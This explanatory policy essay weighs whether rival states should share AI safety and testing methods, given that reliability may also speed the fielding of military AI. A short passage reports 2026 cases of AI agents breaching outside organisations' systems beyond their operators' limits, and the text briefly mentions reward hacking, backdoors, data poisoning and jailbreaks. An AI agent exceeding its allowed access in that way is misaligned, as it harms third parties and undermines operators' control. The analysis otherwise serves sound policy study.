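# Working with Rivals on AI Safety: Fewer Accidents or Faster Military AI?

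## The question and the terms it needs

States that compete in military AI can also work together to make their AI systems fail less often. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania described the difficulty with such work in 2019, in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Collaboration on AI safety and security, they wrote, can reduce the risk of accidents and strategic miscalculation among great powers. It may also make machine-learning techniques more reliable, and so let competitors deploy AI-enabled military systems "more quickly and effectively". (Machine learning is the family of methods in which a program's behaviour comes from examples, and not from rules that a programmer wrote.)

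Imbrie and Kania worried that militaries would rush to deploy unsafe or untested systems to gain an edge. That pressure now appears in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which warns that adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The United States and China have agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted after the two presidents met in Beijing.

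### One test method, two uses

An invented example shows how the same piece of knowledge can both prevent accidents and speed up a weapon's development. A drone carries a camera and a classifier, which is software that assigns each image to a category, here "military vehicle" or "other". The classifier labels 97% of images correctly in clear weather but only 60% in fog. The developers don't know about the drop in accuracy because they tested the drone only on clear days.

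In one test method that could expose the failure, engineers add increasingly dense fog to images of vehicles they have already identified, run the classifier on every version, and record the visibility at which errors exceed an agreed limit. They also check whether the classifier's confidence scores drop as its errors rise, because an operator gets no warning when the system is confident but wrong.

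Now suppose that one state, the sharer, gives this method to a rival, the recipient. The recipient's commanders can use the results to keep the drone on the ground whenever visibility is poor, which reduces accidents without making the drone a better weapon. But the sharer cannot limit the method to this use. The recipient's engineers can also add foggy images to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the test until the errors come under the limit. The drone can then fly on days when it was useless before. Retraining for fog may even help with smoke, which the sharer's own troops might one day use to hide from that drone.

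Real safety techniques can likewise make AI systems more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of an evaluation that measures how well an AI system can help with offensive cyber operations, because developers could also use it to train those abilities into a system. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the term "capability externality" for a gain in a system's performance that is a by-product of work on its safety. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The size of the externality varies between kinds of safety work, and much of the disagreement about sharing is over how large it is.

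### Reliability, assurance and fielding

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which it is used. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST adopts a similar definition from an international standard, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The drone is reliable in clear weather and unreliable in fog, so we can't say whether it is reliable without specifying the conditions. NIST uses a separate word, robustness, for the ability to maintain performance across a variety of circumstances.

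For a weapon, reliability covers effectiveness as well as safety. The stated aim of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to reduce unintended engagements (the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target) to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. A drone that never fires would have no unintended engagements, but the directive expressly rules out defining safety that way.

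Assurance is the evidence and argument a commander or approving official has that a system is reliable and safe enough for a stated use. A system can be reliable without assurance. For example, a drone may work well in fog, but if nobody can show that it does, a cautious military would not use it. Giving that military a good test method could lead it to use the drone without any change to the drone itself.

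Such evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running the system under set conditions and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging the results against what the mission needs. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a document on research priorities for AI safety, describes verification as assessing whether the system works as specified. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The drone passes verification if its specification asks for 95 per cent accuracy in clear weather, but it fails validation if the navy wants it for winter patrols along a foggy coast.

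In arms control, "verification" also means checking that a party keeps an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues use the word broadly enough to cover both meanings and acknowledge that this departs from the established technical sense. "Compliance verification" is the clearer name for the arms-control sense, because inspectors can count a rival's drones without learning whether they work.

The trade-off depends on fielding, which the Department of Defense defines as making a weapon system available for operational use or placing it into such use, as distinct from testing, exercises and experiments. A drone at an arms fair or on a test range therefore doesn't count as fielded. Before the United States fields certain kinds of autonomous weapon, three senior officials must confirm, among other things, that testers assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy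 action. Officials can request a waiver if there is an urgent military need. These rules may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

### Why learned systems are hard to assure

An engineer can find the rule for cutting the throttle in a conventional autopilot's code, but the drone's classifier contains no such rule for "military vehicle". Training has set a very large number of internal values so that the outputs fit the example images, and reading those values reveals little about what the classifier will do with the next image. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, would avoid this problem, but Bucknall and colleagues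 judge the existing methods severely underdeveloped for machine learning and inadequate for complex autonomous agents that interact with people.

That leaves testing, which covers only a sample of the situations a weapon may meet. Ten conditions (fog, dust, snow, low sun and so on) at five levels each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, combinations. Results from the tested combinations carry over to the others only if the system generalises well, and NIST lists poor generalisation beyond the training data among the sources of AI risk. Generalising is harder in war because terrain, equipment and enemy tactics change. Assurance for a learned system can therefore go out of date even if the system stays the same, so the American directive calls for monitoring after fielding to catch changes in the system or its surroundings that require new tests.

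An opponent may also cause the failure on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples that developers use to train the system. With adversarial examples, the attacker alters the input, perhaps by painting a pattern on a truck's roof so that the classifier labels it a bus. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. Sharing a method that hardens the recipient's drone against manipulation therefore also removes a way to defeat the drone. Imbrie and Kania add that tests of a single machine can miss problems in how human operators and automated systems work together, as well as unpredictable interactions among AI systems once several militaries have deployed them.

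### What rivals could do together

"Working together" covers activities that differ greatly in how much technical knowledge changes hands. In rough order, from least to most:

- Common definitions. CSET, in a shorter article restating the trade-off, suggests this as a good place to start. The need is real. The American directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, yet Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a debate in which no one can agree on what the phrase means. Even "safety" is unsettled. It implies a shared vulnerability, while "security" implies an advantage to maximise, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, and CSET notes that Chinese concerns under these headings extend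 to social stability.
- Incident notification. One side tells the other that a system has malfunctioned, either at once, to head off a crisis, or later, so that both can learn from it. The parties must first agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who tells whom.
- Shared standards for TEVV. These fix what a test must cover and how to report the result. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, a digest of the Imbrie and Kania brief, gives as one benefit a common way to judge whether systems can tell military from civilian targets. Governments may weigh the two possible errors differently. A false positive here is a farm truck labelled as military, and a false negative is a tank that the classifier misses.
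- Exchange of test methods. The sharer hands over the fog procedure itself, perhaps with its software and images. A standard that merely requires a fog test leaves the recipient to work out how to run one.
- Joint research. Scientists from both sides work on an open problem, such as how to keep a classifier accurate when conditions shift. Working contact of this kind also passes on tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not carry, such as which shortcuts in simulating fog give misleading results.
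- Transfer of a safety device. The sharer supplies a finished mechanism, or its design, for the recipient to build in. For the drone it might be a unit that measures visibility and orders a return to base when the air is too thick. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization.

The order is only rough. A recipient may learn less from a simple, single-purpose device than from a year of joint research, and a very detailed standard can amount to a test method.

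Another distinction applies across the list. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration" when they pursue those goals jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent on AI without undertaking any joint project. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Two navies coordinate if each promises to test its drones in fog and does so in private with its own methods. Little technical knowledge crosses the border, but neither navy can see whether the other did the work. The Carnegie Endowment essay recommends modest goals for Washington and Beijing, an approach it calls "AI safety in parallel".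 American and Chinese researchers have also collaborated. The planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* included scientists from Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Talks also differ in who takes part. Diplomats call talks among officials Track I, talks that include both officials and outside experts Track 1.5, and talks among non-officials only Track II. CSET recommends Track 1.5 and Track II talks on concrete technical problems, possibly extending later to contacts between militaries.

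### Whom an accident hurts

An accident here means harm that nobody intended, as opposed to deliberate misuse. CSET's *AI Accidents* makes the same distinction, and warns that pressure from competitors may push organisations to adopt AI before they understand its weaknesses. But some accidents with a rival's weapons matter more than others to the side sharing its safety work.

Suppose the drone strikes a truck belonging to the recipient's own army in fog. Only the recipient suffers, so the sharer has little selfish reason to prevent the accident and would welcome it in wartime.

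If the drone instead hits a fishing boat from a third country, or one of the sharer's own vessels, it harms people who had no say in the decision to field it. RAND raises a larger version of this worry, a catastrophic AI accident in China whose effects spread beyond its borders.

The remaining danger is an accident that the other side mistakes for an attack, even if it injures no one. In CSET's example, Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to field by 2027, loses its way and enters another state's territorial waters. Militaries tend to judge each other by worst-case possibilities, so the state that finds the drone may respond as if the attack were deliberate. Incident notification could help even if the drone became no more reliable, but the message would have to be credible, since a state that really was attacking could send the same one. Better performance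 in fog would reduce all of these accidents at once, including those among the recipient's own troops, which the sharer has no interest in preventing.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of sharing AI safety work with a rival argue that accidents with the rival's AI endanger others enough to justify helping the rival avoid them. Opponents argue that making a rival's AI more reliable also helps the rival field it, and that a rival with working AI weapons is more dangerous than one whose AI is prone to accidents. Advocates of selective sharing would pass on only safety work that reduces accidents while adding little to what the rival's weapons can do.

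Much of the dispute is about facts. The first question is whether unreliability holds a rival back. Withholding the test method delays the weapon if the recipient would wait until its drone works in fog, but if the recipient would field the drone anyway, withholding the method causes no delay and does nothing to prevent accidents. Imbrie and Kania thought that the challenges of testing and assurance might slow military adoption, but they left the question of how sensitive different countries are to safety and reliability for later work. A second question is the extent of risk compensation, which means using a technology more, or more dangerously, because it has become safer. People on all sides also appeal to history, but they disagree about the effects of earlier transfers of safety knowledge between rivals. It is also uncertain whether a rival would accept the help. Bucknall and colleagues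 point out that jointly built systems give a partner the chance to insert a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, and a recipient that suspects one in the fog-testing software has good reason to refuse it.

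## The case for working with rivals on AI reliability

Supporters of sharing argue mainly that it serves the sharer's own interest. A state cannot inspect or repair a rival's faulty weapons, but those weapons may hit it. One reason Bucknall and colleagues give for cooperation between rivals is that a leader in some technology may share it unilaterally when this serves the leader's own interests. Their example is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links. The argument for doing something similar with AI depends on the risk that a malfunction in one country could lead another to open fire.

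### From malfunction to armed response

In Imbrie and Kania's example, the nuclear-armed drone Poseidon strays into another state's waters. The navy that detects it cannot tell from its course whether it is malfunctioning or attacking, so its officers assume the worst and report a possible attack. Their government must then decide whether to sink the drone, put its own nuclear forces on alert, or call Moscow and wait. If it sinks the drone or raises the alert, Russian commanders may not know whether the move is defensive or the start of an attack, and they could assume the worst too.

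Lost drones are only one possible cause of this sequence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), also lists untested interactions between AI-enabled systems on the battlefield, and people or machines misperceiving signals. The commission expected AI to speed up warfare in general, which would leave less time to calm a crisis.

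Some invented numbers make the pathway easier to reason about. Suppose a rival's drones fly 20,000 missions a year near other states' forces, and one mission in 1,000 goes astray. That makes 20 stray drones. If half of them look as though they might be attacking, the other side reads one in five of those as a real attack, and it answers one in ten of those readings with force, then the yearly number of armed responses is

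20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.2,

or one every five years. Halving the malfunction rate would make that one every ten years. So would an incident hotline that halved the share of misreadings, and the two together would bring it down to one in twenty years. But the first number can change too. If the recipient flies twice as many missions because its drones have improved, the gain from halving the malfunction rate disappears. The fractions are also unlikely to stay the same in a crisis, when officers are quicker to suspect an attack.

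### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Poseidon accident is hypothetical, but in documented cases automated weapons have misidentified targets and people have acted on the errors. Imbrie and Kania cite John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, when they warn about the risks of people working with automated systems. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks objects in the air, classifies them as aircraft or types of missile, and can run much of an engagement automatically.

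On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the battery's crew, it seemed to be coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threats in Iraq, that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

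Ten days later, Patriot software mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The unit fired and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Between these two losses, a Patriot radar mistakenly locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's instruments warned him that a radar was targeting him. He assumed it was hostile and fired a missile that hit it, though nobody was hurt. The whole pathway, from the mistaken lock to the shot, occurred within a single country's armed forces.

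Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a learned system would fail. They do show that trained crews acted on a wrong classification because they had little time and thought they would die otherwise. Rivals would have even less information than these crews did, since they don't share identification codes or a chain of command.

### AI agents in other organisations' systems

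More recent failures involve AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on a computer. In several cases in 2026, agents run by AI developers entered the systems of outside organisations. One was the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its August 2026 technical report that its own agents had probably carried out that attack. The summary of Stanford FSI's podcast episode *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* opens with the breach. Another case involved an Australian government portal.

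All of these agents were civilian. The cases are evidence only for the first part of the pathway, in which an AI system exceeds the limits its operators meant to set and reaches people who had no part in running it, sometimes in another country. How a government interprets such an intrusion depends largely on where it comes from. A phone call will probably settle the matter if the agent belongs to a company in a friendly country. But if it belongs to a rival's military laboratory, the intrusion looks like spying or preparation for an attack, and the government has little reason to believe the laboratory's denial.

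### What supporters propose

Imbrie and Kania propose engaging with rivals in stages, which CSET's shorter article sets out. After agreeing on definitions, experts would discuss specific technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, and robustness to shifts in context, such as the fog in the drone example. Joint research could begin on a topic such as standards for verifying and validating autonomous vehicles. Governments could also add AI safety to existing American dialogues with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability.

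Technical transfer comes last, and only if the earlier stages prove effective. Governments could then open channels for sharing AI research that makes unintentional use less likely as it spreads, such as failsafe mechanisms or supervisory algorithms, which are programs that monitor other systems. CSET concedes that such sharing could be one-sided or that a partner could exploit it. It proposes seeking reciprocity, evaluating the results regularly, and taking precautions against espionage and unwanted technology transfer. The first exchanges would also test whether the approach can work.

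Jason Matheny proposed a transferable safety device, a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was then a member of the national security commission and the founding director of CSET, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. The comparison is attractive because a lock on a nuclear weapon prevents unauthorized use without adding to the weapon's range, accuracy or explosive power. A similar lock on the drone might stop it from releasing a weapon until someone enters a code. But the lock would not prevent errors caused by fog, because an authorized commander could still send out a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank. An AI lock might also be harder to share than a nuclear one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites a 2024 study by Ding for the lesson that sharing more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation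 and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

NSCAI recommended something close to Matheny's lock. It was concerned about the unregulated spread of sophisticated autonomous weapons and wanted the United States to build "proliferation-resistant features" into them, such as standard ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. It also wanted the United States to "potentially share" these features "with Russia and China". The United States gains if a thief cannot operate a stolen Chinese drone, and the lock does not help the drone find its targets.

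The commission also wanted American officials to use security talks with both countries to explain how unsafe systems could cause escalation and to stress the need for rigorous TEVV. Urging a rival to test its weapons reveals far less than showing it how to do so. The commission further recommended developing technology that would let a state demonstrate that its weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details.

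The commission that made these proposals rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, and *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes its task as developing strategies for the rapid integration of AI into American military operations. Its members wanted the United States to win the competition but still saw a reason to help rivals keep control of their weapons.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, makes a related case about civilian frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People anywhere could use such a model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, so weak safeguards in one country endanger the other. The article cites American government research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safety controls. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from a model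 made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share their methods of looking for risks, but not what they find. Officials and scientists could discuss how to organise red teams, which are groups that probe a model for weaknesses. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI help lets people make dangerous compounds faster, using harmless experiments as stand-ins. Neither side would reveal the exact tactics that made a model misbehave. They could discuss content filters and other safeguards outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

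Method and findings are harder to separate when the system is a weapon. A developer can describe how it organises a red team while keeping its best jailbreaks secret. But once the recipient's engineers have the general method for testing the drone in fog, they can run it on their own drone and get the findings themselves.

The same difficulty affects a claim in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop. The claim is that safety and performance are separate streams of research, so developers can coordinate on safety while restricting access to performance research. The example given is a language model that refuses to give details about bomb-building, and teaching a model to refuse adds nothing to what it knows about bombs. But a target classifier is safe largely because it can tell a farm truck from a tank, and the same ability makes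 it useful in an attack.

### Would most failures hurt only the rival?

Critics could also use the Patriot cases to argue against cooperation. The missiles killed two British airmen and one American, all from the coalition operating them. Weapons are near their own side's forces much of the time, so those forces are often the most likely victims of accidents. If the same is true of a rival's AI, a country that helped make it more reliable would be giving up valuable knowledge mainly to protect the rival's soldiers.

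Supporters can accept this and reply that the rare exceptions matter more. Even if 99 failures in 100 harm only the recipient, the remaining one might involve a nuclear-armed drone in someone else's waters. The sharer could also limit its help to weapons whose failures are most likely to harm others, such as drones that patrol disputed seas. Knight and Singer similarly limit their proposal to "severe global dangers that unambiguously threaten both countries". *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, cites civil aviation and nuclear safety as precedents, fields in which states began with narrow, practical measures and built wider arrangements later.

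The reply works for that small group of weapons, but it doesn't justify general help with reliability. If a drone never leaves the interior of the recipient's country, improving its classifier does almost nothing for the safety of the country that helped. Governments may also find it harder to agree on accidents than on misuse. GCSP sees them converging on four catastrophic risks. The one closest to unreliability is a highly autonomous system that its operators cannot reliably predict or control, and GCSP calls it the most debated of the four.

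Supporters could also argue that sharing would protect civilians whom a rival's weapons might kill by mistake. NSCAI calls target misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat, and says that more accurate recognition could reduce civilian casualties. This moral reason for sharing applies even where the government that shares is in no danger itself. However, a government that shares for this reason must accept that the same accuracy may lead to the deaths of its own soldiers if war comes.

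### Are an opponent's unreliable weapons an advantage?

In war, soldiers are safer if enemy drones can't see through fog. A country that helps a rival fix this flaw gives up that protection, and it cannot take the knowledge back when relations get worse.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that a rival's unreliable AI is an advantage only during a war, but it can also cause accidents in peacetime or in a crisis that both sides still hope to end without fighting. The country deciding whether to share its methods can't control when a fault appears. The same navigation fault that makes a drone miss its target in battle could have sent it across a border a year earlier.

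Supporters of cooperation can also argue that the rival will field the weapons whether or not they work. NSCAI wrote that Russia had shown it was willing to deploy risky and under-tested weapons, and that it had used poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles in combat in Syria. If so, refusing to help a rival doesn't reduce the number of weapons it fields, and leaves those weapons with more faults. But the example also supports the objection to helping, because Russia's opponents in Syria were presumably better off facing vehicles that performed poorly. The commission had less evidence about China. It said that the Chinese and Russian processes for testing autonomous weapons are secret, "if they exist at all".

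A third reply is that cooperation could ease the pressure to rush. The commission described automated nuclear command as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has a reason to do something that leaves both worse off. Each state has less incentive to build a risky launch system if it is confident that the other is not building one. Supporters could argue that the same applies to other weapons, and that a state will test its systems more patiently if it believes its rival is doing the same. This is less convincing for conventional weapons. The commission expected success in battle to depend increasingly on AI performance, so news that a rival's drones now work well could just as easily make a state hurry.

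The replies are strongest for weapons whose failure could set off a nuclear crisis, because even a state that expects to win a conventional war has little to gain if its opponent loses control of such a weapon. For ordinary battlefield systems, much depends on how likely war is. A government that expects to fight a rival within a few years has good reason not to help that rival fix drones that can't see in fog.

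## The case for withholding help

Opponents of sharing apply that reasoning in peacetime too, because a weapon that a rival fields in a quiet year will still be there if war comes later. Their argument has four steps:

1. Commanders do not field weapons that they cannot trust.
2. Assurance gives them that trust.
3. Help with assurance therefore brings fielding forward.
4. A rival's working weapons cost the sharer more than the rival's accidents do.

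The first three steps of this argument come mostly from defence analysts. Politicians have mostly argued the fourth step, or simply that China is not a trustworthy partner.

### From trust to fielding

The case for withholding help starts from the claim that militaries will not use unreliable AI. The American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also wanted to share weapon locks with Russia and China, wrote in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress will not fund them. The commission meant American leaders, but Chinese generals, who face no such legislature, also have reason to avoid a drone that might bomb their own trucks.

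For the second step, the commission cites an international standard on assurance, under which the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need for confidence in it. The commission thought that testing methods for older systems could not provide those grounds for AI, and that the United States would need an entirely new type of TEVV. If so, good test methods are scarce, and a rival would gain by getting them early. Assurance has since become a condition of sale in the United States. Under President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, contracts require AI that performs reliably, holds up beyond expected conditions and follows the commander's intent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

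An example with invented numbers shows how much time a shared test method could save. Suppose an army will not fly its drone in fog until tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one mission in 100 will go wrong. It needs 299 foggy flights in a row without a failure, because a drone that failed on 1% of missions would have only a 5% chance of such a run (0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.05). At two flights a week, that takes nearly three years. If a rival shares a fog simulation realistic enough to replace five flights in six, the army needs only about 50 real flights and finishes in six months.

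*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raises the same worry about confidence-building measures, which are steps that states take to avoid a war neither side wants. For example, militaries could publish how they test their AI. If this succeeds, potential adversaries learn to design better tests and may field more effective weapons. The paper describes the same drawback for international testing standards and shared civilian research on AI safety.

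But CNAS also points out that rigorous testing slows development. An army that had planned to skip the fog tests would field a better drone if it adopted the sharer's method, but it would field it later. Help with assurance may therefore slow down a careless military that uses it, even though it speeds up a cautious one.

### Seatbelts and brakes

A RAND commentary from January 2025 compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". The more robust and controllable an AI system is, the more likely its owners are to use it where failure would be serious. American officials once similarly feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

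RAND gives three ways this could increase the danger to the United States. The most direct is that China becomes a more formidable competitor, which could happen without any accident.

China might also put AI into military roles once the technology is somewhat safer but still unreliable, and a failure there could spark a crisis. Suppose a rival keeps its drones away from other states' forces because one mission in 1,000 goes astray. With the sharer's help, the rate falls to one in 2,000, and the commanders decide this is good enough. They start flying 20,000 missions a year near those forces, and ten drones a year go astray there, where none did before. The commanders may also expect too much of the improved drone. The national security commission warned that people can over-trust machines, and that it is hard to know in advance where an AI system's competence ends.

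RAND's remaining concern is a catastrophic accident that spreads beyond China's borders. An AI system that advises the operators of a power grid can do only limited harm when it fails. A failure could be much worse if the system has performed well for years and the operators have let it control the grid.

These possibilities weaken the case for sharing more than the loss of a battlefield advantage does. If commanders really do wait for assurance before using their drones, withholding help keeps the drones on the ground and so prevents the same accidents that supporters of sharing expect help to prevent. RAND still favours US engagement with rivals on less technical subjects.

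### Are working weapons worse than accidents?

CNAS left this question open, writing that a country would have to consider whether an adversary's better AI or its unsafe AI was the greater danger. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, expressed no such doubt when he said in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data that flow into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States". The official aim of American policy also leaves little room for helping a rival. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, sent senior commanders an AI strategy that begins with the president's policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI.

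Weapons that work as intended can cause instability as well as battlefield losses. CNAS describes a fear, shared by Chinese and American scholars, that AI could make combat too fast for people to control. Each side might then hand decisions to machines just to keep up. As US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines decided faster, even if they decided badly. A rival's success with autonomous weapons could therefore lead the country that helped it to take more risks with its own weapons. Leaders may also become more willing to use force if they think AI puts fewer of their soldiers in danger.

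The comparison with accidents depends on how likely war is and how often a small clash turns into one. In another invented example, help lets the rival's drones fight in fog a year sooner. The chance of war in that year is 2%, and the improved drones would kill 1,000 more of the sharer's soldiers if war broke out. Helping therefore adds 20 expected deaths among those soldiers.

Now suppose that the drones already fly near the sharer's forces, and that the same help lowers the expected number of armed clashes that year by 0.1. If each clash kills ten of the sharer's people, helping saves one life on average, and withholding is clearly better. But if one clash in 50 grows into a war that kills 10,000 of them, helping saves another

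0.1 × 1/50 × 10,000 = 20 lives,

and the two policies come out about even. Nobody has good data on how often such clashes would escalate, so people who agree about everything else could still disagree about sharing.

### A lead of months

The main objection to withholding is that a capable rival will find the same methods itself. RAND accepts that this is partly true, since China has highly skilled AI researchers and hoarding an insight may only delay its discovery. Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Paper counts don't measure how quickly an army's engineers would work out a fog test, but this growth makes a permanent American lead in safety research look unlikely.

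RAND replies that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading AI laboratories becomes much faster. In January 2025 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, put the overall American lead at six to 18 months, according to the WFIN news report *DeepSeek fallout*. A technique that saved Chinese developers three months would cut a six-month lead in half, or an 18-month lead by a sixth.

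A few months could matter militarily. War might break out in that time, or the sharer could use it to prepare a defence, such as smoke that the drone can't see through. A rival that fields its drone earlier also starts collecting data from real missions earlier, and can train the next version on it.

However, RAND was writing about AI development in general, and weapons often take longer to build than software. If the factory won't deliver its first drone for two years, and the rival's engineers would have found the fog test within six months, giving them the test today doesn't get the drone fielded any sooner. Saving the rival a few months matters when assurance is the last thing delaying the weapon.

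The objection also weakens the case for sharing. If the rival will have the test in six months anyway, the sharer's help prevents only six months of accidents. In the example of the 20 lives, halving the delay would halve both the expected losses and the expected savings from helping, so the balance between them would stay the same.

### Safety talks as a bargaining chip

Another argument for withholding help applies even to a safety device that would do nothing for a rival's weapons. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, make it in *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), a commentary that Force Distance Times and the foundation both published. They expect Beijing to trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for looser restrictions on its access to advanced American technology and data. They also expect it to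 sign agreements that make the United States less competitive, break them, and then ask for more concessions in return for keeping its word. On this view, the American wish for safety gives China leverage, because China can demand concessions for each meeting and each promise.

Their main precedent is nuclear power. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of its nuclear energy programme. While Westinghouse worked there over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from it, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also accuse Beijing of breaking promises on climate and on sanctions against North Korea. They conclude that "cooperation should be earned, not assumed".

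The Westinghouse case shows that a partner can steal technology under cover of a commercial agreement. It is weaker evidence about safety talks, which the United States could hold without handing over any designs. A closer precedent is the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls it short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Even so, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel favours talks, starting with one or two subjects where progress looks possible.

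Some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television, has warned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology, according to The Korea Times. The newspaper's commentary recommends keeping the talks separate from the wider economic contest, so that neither government can use safety to win trade concessions. This would answer much of de la Bruyère and Picarsic's objection if both governments kept to it. But a government that wants relief from export controls has an obvious reason to link them to the safety talks.

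"Earned" could mean something outsiders can check. China Media Project argues that observers should measure Chinese promises on AI against unresolved safety failures, though it also calls international cooperation "a must". Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year. The American government could ask for better reporting before offering technical help, and China would give up little by agreeing.

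### Withholding in Congress

The strictest version of this policy is Senator Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill would ban Americans from intentionally doing AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or from transferring information about such research to or from China. Organisations that broke the law would face fines of up to $100 million, and individuals up to $1 million. The bill contains no exemption for safety work, so it would appear to cover the fog test. Had it been law, American scientists might also have faced penalties for drafting research priorities with colleagues from Tsinghua University for the *Singapore Consensus*.

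The ban covers transfers in both directions, so Americans would also lose access to Chinese findings. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists the bill as introduced, the first stage in Congress.

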